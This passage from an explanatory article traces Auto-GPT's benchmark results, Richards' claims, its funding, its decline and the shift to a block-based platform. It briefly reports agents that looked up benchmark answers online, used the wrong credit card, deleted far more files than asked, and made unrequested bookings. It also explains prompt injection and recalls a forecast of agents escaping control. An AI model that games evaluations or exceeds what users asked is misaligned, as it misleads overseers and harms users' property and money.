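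Auto-GPT's percentages correspond to 21 correct answers out of 146 at Level 1 and one out of 245 at Level 2. Mialon and colleagues call its results "disappointing" for Level 2, "and even Level 1 compared to GPT4 without plugins". The Level 1 comparison is wrong by their own table, where Auto-GPT scored about five points higher than GPT-4 alone at Level 1, though it scored lower at Level 2. Over all 466 questions, Auto-GPT got about 4.7% right and GPT-4 alone about 4.2%, so the loop, memory and web access together made almost no difference to the total. They did make the answers much slower, and at Level 1 Auto-GPT took longer than people did.

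GPT-4 gained much more than this from plugins, but a person chose them for each question. This gave GPT-4 an advantage over Auto-GPT, which had to choose its own tools. The researchers suspected that Auto-GPT's prompts and settings were partly to blame for its weak results and called for a new evaluation.

The scores have since risen about as far as they can. In June 2026 the top entry on Hugging Face's official *GAIA Leaderboard* scored 93.4% overall and 87.8% at Level 3, slightly above the human scores in the original paper. The entry combines four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both far stronger than GPT-4. The organisers have closed their ranking for the practice questions, whose answers are public, because it was "no longer informative".

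A research group at Princeton University runs its own tests of agents on GAIA and gets lower figures. The best of the 15 agents in Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* ranking answered 79.2% correctly. Scores can depend heavily on the scaffolding. Princeton HAL's older table, *GAIA Benchmark*, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at 64% with the group's own general-purpose scaffold and 36% with another. Mialon and colleagues may therefore have been right to suspect Auto-GPT's code as well as the model.

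### Vague goals and exact answers

The trials and benchmarks did not measure quite what Auto-GPT's users wanted to know. Enthusiasts posted their best runs, which is why Jim Fan called the demonstrations cherry-picked, but people who had lost $10 also had a reason to post. A success rate cannot be estimated from these reports, and many omit which model chose the steps.

The benchmarks give success rates, but for carefully worded tasks. GAIA questions are precise by design, while real requests are often vague, as Piltch's request for a website was. Meta's *Gaia2 Leaderboard* describes a successor to GAIA that adds unclear instructions, changing conditions and time limits. GAIA also grades only the final answer and has no tasks that involve uploading a file or booking a table, so an unrequested restaurant reservation could not have affected Auto-GPT's score.

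Such behaviour appears only in the record of an agent's steps. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined such records for newer agents on four other benchmarks. They found that some agents looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and some used the wrong credit card to book flights. They also warned that agents can still get trapped in loops.

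Auto-GPT did best on short tasks in both the trials and the benchmarks. Its GAIA score fell almost to zero between Level 1 and Level 2, and in ordinary use it was mostly good for lists and simple research. The choice of model also made a large difference. A reviewer for the website MakeUseOf, who asked Auto-GPT for the best laptops on the market, got a more thorough report with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5, and in ALFWorld GPT-4 solved more than six times as many games. Piltch and O'Dell's bills suggest that they were mostly using GPT-3.5. Some of the disappointment in April 2023 was therefore with a weaker agent than the "GPT-4 in a loop" that people had read about, although the GAIA results show that the GPT-4 version was still far from reliable.

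## What Richards said, and how interest faded

Richards himself raised some of the expectations that Auto-GPT failed to meet, although his first aim was modest. In early April 2023 he told Motherboard, Vice's technology site, that he had started out wanting an AI to email him the day's AI news. According to Know Your Meme, he wanted the program's first version to test whether GPT-4 could thrive in business if it made the decisions itself. He gave a more theoretical explanation in OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview for a British open-technology body. He had believed that a language model's predictions were a reasonable imitation of a single "thought", and that ordinary code, especially techniques from video games, could chain such thoughts into a "mind".

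### Richards' claims and his warnings

On the project page, Richards and his fellow developers called Auto-GPT "just an experiment" and warned about its cost and about continuous mode. But in the page's opening paragraph, Significant Gravitas described it as "one of the first examples of GPT-4 running fully autonomously". That was true only of continuous mode, which the developers advised people not to use. Richards also told Motherboard that he still recommended human supervision. The list of limitations came near the bottom of the page, after long installation instructions, followed by a disclaimer making users responsible for whatever the agent did, including anything illegal. In a somewhat later copy of the page, Significant Gravitas more accurately called Auto-GPT an "attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous".

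The idea of a business that runs itself also came partly from Richards. In early April, The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* reported, citing the team, that the program was meant to develop and manage business ideas and generate income. By version 0.2.2, later that month, the developers had removed that description and were warning that Auto-GPT might do badly in real businesses. But the software still offered Entrepreneur-GPT as its default role, and the page invited readers to talk to "the AI itself" on a Twitter account named Entrepreneur-GPT. The later copy of the page doesn't include that invitation.

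Richards was least careful about self-improvement. On 1 April he tweeted that Auto-GPT could now write and run Python scripts, which allowed it to "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". The Decoder repeated the claim but added the word "supposedly". In discussions of AI risk, recursive self-improvement usually means that an AI designs a more capable AI, which then designs a better one. Auto-GPT could write a script, read the error message and try to correct the script. Even if it had rewritten its own scaffolding, the OpenAI model it relied on would have stayed the same.

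He also told Motherboard that Auto-GPT turned "an advanced auto-complete" into an independent agent that could learn from its mistakes. This was partly true within a single run. Auto-GPT included error messages in the next prompt, and O'Dell's agent changed search engines after getting poor results. But by default, the agent lost what it had learned when the run ended unless it had saved it to a file.

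Few people saw Richards' claims until others repeated them. His 30 March demonstration had about 10,600 views after two weeks, according to Know Your Meme. On 2 April Karpathy quoted one of Richards' tweets and added his remark about the next frontier of prompt engineering. The post got more than 4,700 likes in ten days, and Know Your Meme credits it with setting off the surge of interest. Karpathy also took the business idea further than Richards had, predicting "AutoOrgs" made up of "AutoCEOs" and "AutoCFOs".

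Richards' largest claim that month was about jobs. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) quotes a tweet in which he wrote that Auto-GPT could "save humanity from mass job loss" caused by closed-source AI, because everyone would have their own team of agents. He told OpenUK that a large corporation that developed such agents in secret would use them to eliminate expensive jobs and keep the money it had paid in wages, but that an individual could compete if everyone had the same agents.

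The argument depends on agents good enough to do those jobs, which Auto-GPT was not. It also depends on open code giving everyone equal access, but only Auto-GPT's scaffolding was open. The model belonged to OpenAI, which charged for every token and had not yet given everyone access to GPT-4. Richards' company later restricted some of its own code. According to AI Engineer, the original agent has the permissive MIT licence, but parts of the newer platform have one that forbids competing hosted services.

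### Richards on AGI

Richards does not seem to have called Auto-GPT an AGI, or a step toward one, in 2023. His tweets and the project page were about autonomy. He came nearest in the OpenUK interview, where he said that AI "solves intelligence" and could therefore indirectly solve almost every problem humanity faces. He also said that "Before Super Intelligence", AI like AutoGPT (the project had dropped its hyphen by then) could take over the drudgery of working with computers, but he did not say that AutoGPT would grow into superintelligence. His description of thoughts chained into a mind does resemble the proto-AGI argument about loops, though he was explaining how he designed the program and made no prediction about where the design would lead.

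His colleague Silen Naihin, a founding engineer at the company, was much less reserved. Richards and Naihin (2023), in *The Future of Work*, presented the project at the AI Engineer Summit in San Francisco that October. Richards spoke for a few seconds, then handed over to Naihin, who called code "the stepping stone to AGI", reasoning that a motivated programmer can get almost anything done. Speaking for the company, Naihin told the audience that "our end goal is a digital AGI to augment all of humanity". His personal web page also lists "The sparks of AGI" among AutoGPT's press notices, echoing the title of the Microsoft paper, which was about GPT-4 on its own.

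### Stars, funding and use

In June 2023 the New York Times reported that Auto-GPT tended to get stuck in loops. A Reuters report the next month, which Carrier Management (2023) republished, drew on interviews with about two dozen entrepreneurs, investors and AI experts. Eight developers described the agents of the time as mere proofs of concept that often froze or made senseless suggestions. They warned that an agent with full access to a computer or to payment details could wipe a drive or buy the wrong thing. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, said that users had to watch an agent constantly, like a baby, and he had decided to offer a copilot that worked under human supervision instead.

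Investors were nevertheless putting more money into agents because of what the technology might become. According to the same report, $1.3 billion had gone to Inflection AI, which was developing a personal assistant, and $415 million to Adept, whose software operated business programs. At least 100 serious projects were trying to turn agents into products. Kanjun Qiu, who ran a company developing AI for agents, and four other developers expected the first reliable agents within a year, in narrow areas such as coding and marketing.

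In October, a colleague of Naihin's announced at the summit that the venture capital firm Redpoint had invested $12 million in AutoGPT. Another colleague told the audience that the project had passed 150,000 GitHub stars the week before and had more than 460 contributors and an online community of 47,000.

In his part of the talk, Naihin said that in the early months contributors had proposed a change to the code about every two hours, and the team had no way to tell whether a change made the agent better or worse. They eventually built a benchmark, and the success rate of open-source agents on it rose from 35% to 55% during August. Naihin called the data "very noisy" and said he would not put it in a research paper. He also described a user who had asked an open-source agent to delete one type of file from one folder, but the agent deleted every file of that type on the laptop. He thought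 even a 99% success rate was too low for a commercial product, because a single bad email could lose a contract.

The New York Times reported on looping again that month, and the poor GAIA results followed in November. Soon after, following a hackathon that AutoGPT had organised, Significant Gravitas listed another team's program, evo.ninja, as the "Current Best Agent" on the project's own page.

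The total number of stars doesn't show the decline because people seldom take a star back, so the rate of new stars is more informative. In mid-April 2023 the project was gaining about 4,500 a day. Between 21 April and early October it gained some 50,000, or about 300 a day. New interest had therefore fallen by more than 90% within six months of the release. AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026) gives a total of about 186,900 for August 2026, or roughly 35 new stars a day since the summit.

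Forks are a slightly better sign of activity. A fork is a user's own copy of a project's code, and OpenUK put the number at 49,000. Richards described them as nearly fifty thousand projects trying to build something on AutoGPT's technology. That overstates the activity, because making a fork takes one click and programmers routinely make one just to propose a small correction. By August 2026 the number was about 46,000, so if both figures are right, people had deleted more forks than they had made since OpenUK's count.

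The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in 2025 that most people had abandoned Auto-GPT and BabyAGI by the end of 2023. His account fits the slowdown in GitHub stars and the poor results, but there is no user count to confirm it.

### From a loop to blocks

Richards told OpenUK that in 2024 the technology would become "an indispensable part of the lives of individuals all over the world". On 24 September that year, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024) announced a different product, a system for building and running "continuous agents". It was intended to solve problems that had "long hindered widespread adoption".

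On the platform, users assemble a workflow from blocks. A block might call a language model, connect to an outside service, run a script or check a condition, and the connections between blocks set the order in which they run. In the headphone example, a user could set up the search, the reading of the page and the writing of the file in advance, then add a check that stops the run if any battery life is missing. The original Auto-GPT left all of this to the model, which could make up the missing figure. The platform gives users more control, but somebody has to know the steps beforehand.

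AutoGPT's *Introducing Agent Blocks* (2024) compares the original program to a jack-of-all-trades, "ultimately limited by the need to be a generalist", and recommends teams of specialised agents. A year earlier, Naihin had told the summit that the goal was a generalist agent.

Since then the company has partly returned to its earlier approach. According to AI Engineer, a feature called AutoPilot now turns a request in plain English into an agent, which users can open in the visual builder to inspect each step. AutoGPT also offers ready-made "experts" for particular jobs, such as Kai, which sorts an inbox and prepares for meetings. The original program still exists as AutoGPT Classic.

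### Why the loop failed with GPT-4

Lee attributed the decline to GPT-4, which lost focus over long tasks. Later models stayed focused because developers trained them differently.

GPT-4 learned mainly by predicting text that people had written. Such text contains few examples of a model making a mistake and then recovering, so GPT-4 had little practice at recovering when the loop put one of its mistakes into the next prompt. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. A model trained this way makes mistakes during training and scores higher when it recovers from them.

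This explains more than the company's complaint about generalists does. If breadth had been the main fault, general agents would still be failing, but they have improved greatly. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark that Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were paid to do them. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2. The best agent still falls short on more than half of the projects, and Anthropic's figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was only about 21%.

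The improvement cannot all be due to training, because scaffolding also got better in the same years and much larger context windows let models refer back to their earlier steps. Narrowing the task was still a sensible response in 2024, when companies had to build on the models available.

### Mowshowitz's forecasts

In April 2023 Mowshowitz made a long list of predictions about agents, and warned that he would probably change his mind about many of them by the end of May. He thought that in the short term agents would remain severely limited and could fairly be called "overhyped", and that improvements would not bring a string of major accomplishments or of major incidents. The rest of 2023 went much as he expected.

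He also predicted that the most successful agents would for a while be "less universal, less auto, and more bounded", choosing from tricks that developers already knew to work and often asking a person for help. Srinivas's copilot and AutoGPT's blocks both fit that description. Richards also warned that prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent obeys them as if they had come from its user, would be a major problem. Naihin raised the same danger at the summit six months later and expected it never to go away entirely.

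Mowshowitz was right that better models would make the agents much more robust, but his timing was too optimistic. He guessed that economically important effects would begin with a model like GPT-4.5, or in about a year if such a model was slow to arrive. Two and a half years later, the best agent on the Remote Labor Index still failed 97.5% of the projects. However, the index covers many kinds of freelance work, and agents became useful for programming sooner than for most other kinds.

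Two other predictions look worse. Mowshowitz expected that by the end of 2023 people would have released agents onto the internet that nobody could control or shut down. That year's agents froze in the middle of ordinary errands, so they were unlikely to escape human control. He also thought loops would be "easy enough to fix", but they were still a problem for Auto-GPT that October and for much stronger agents in 2025.
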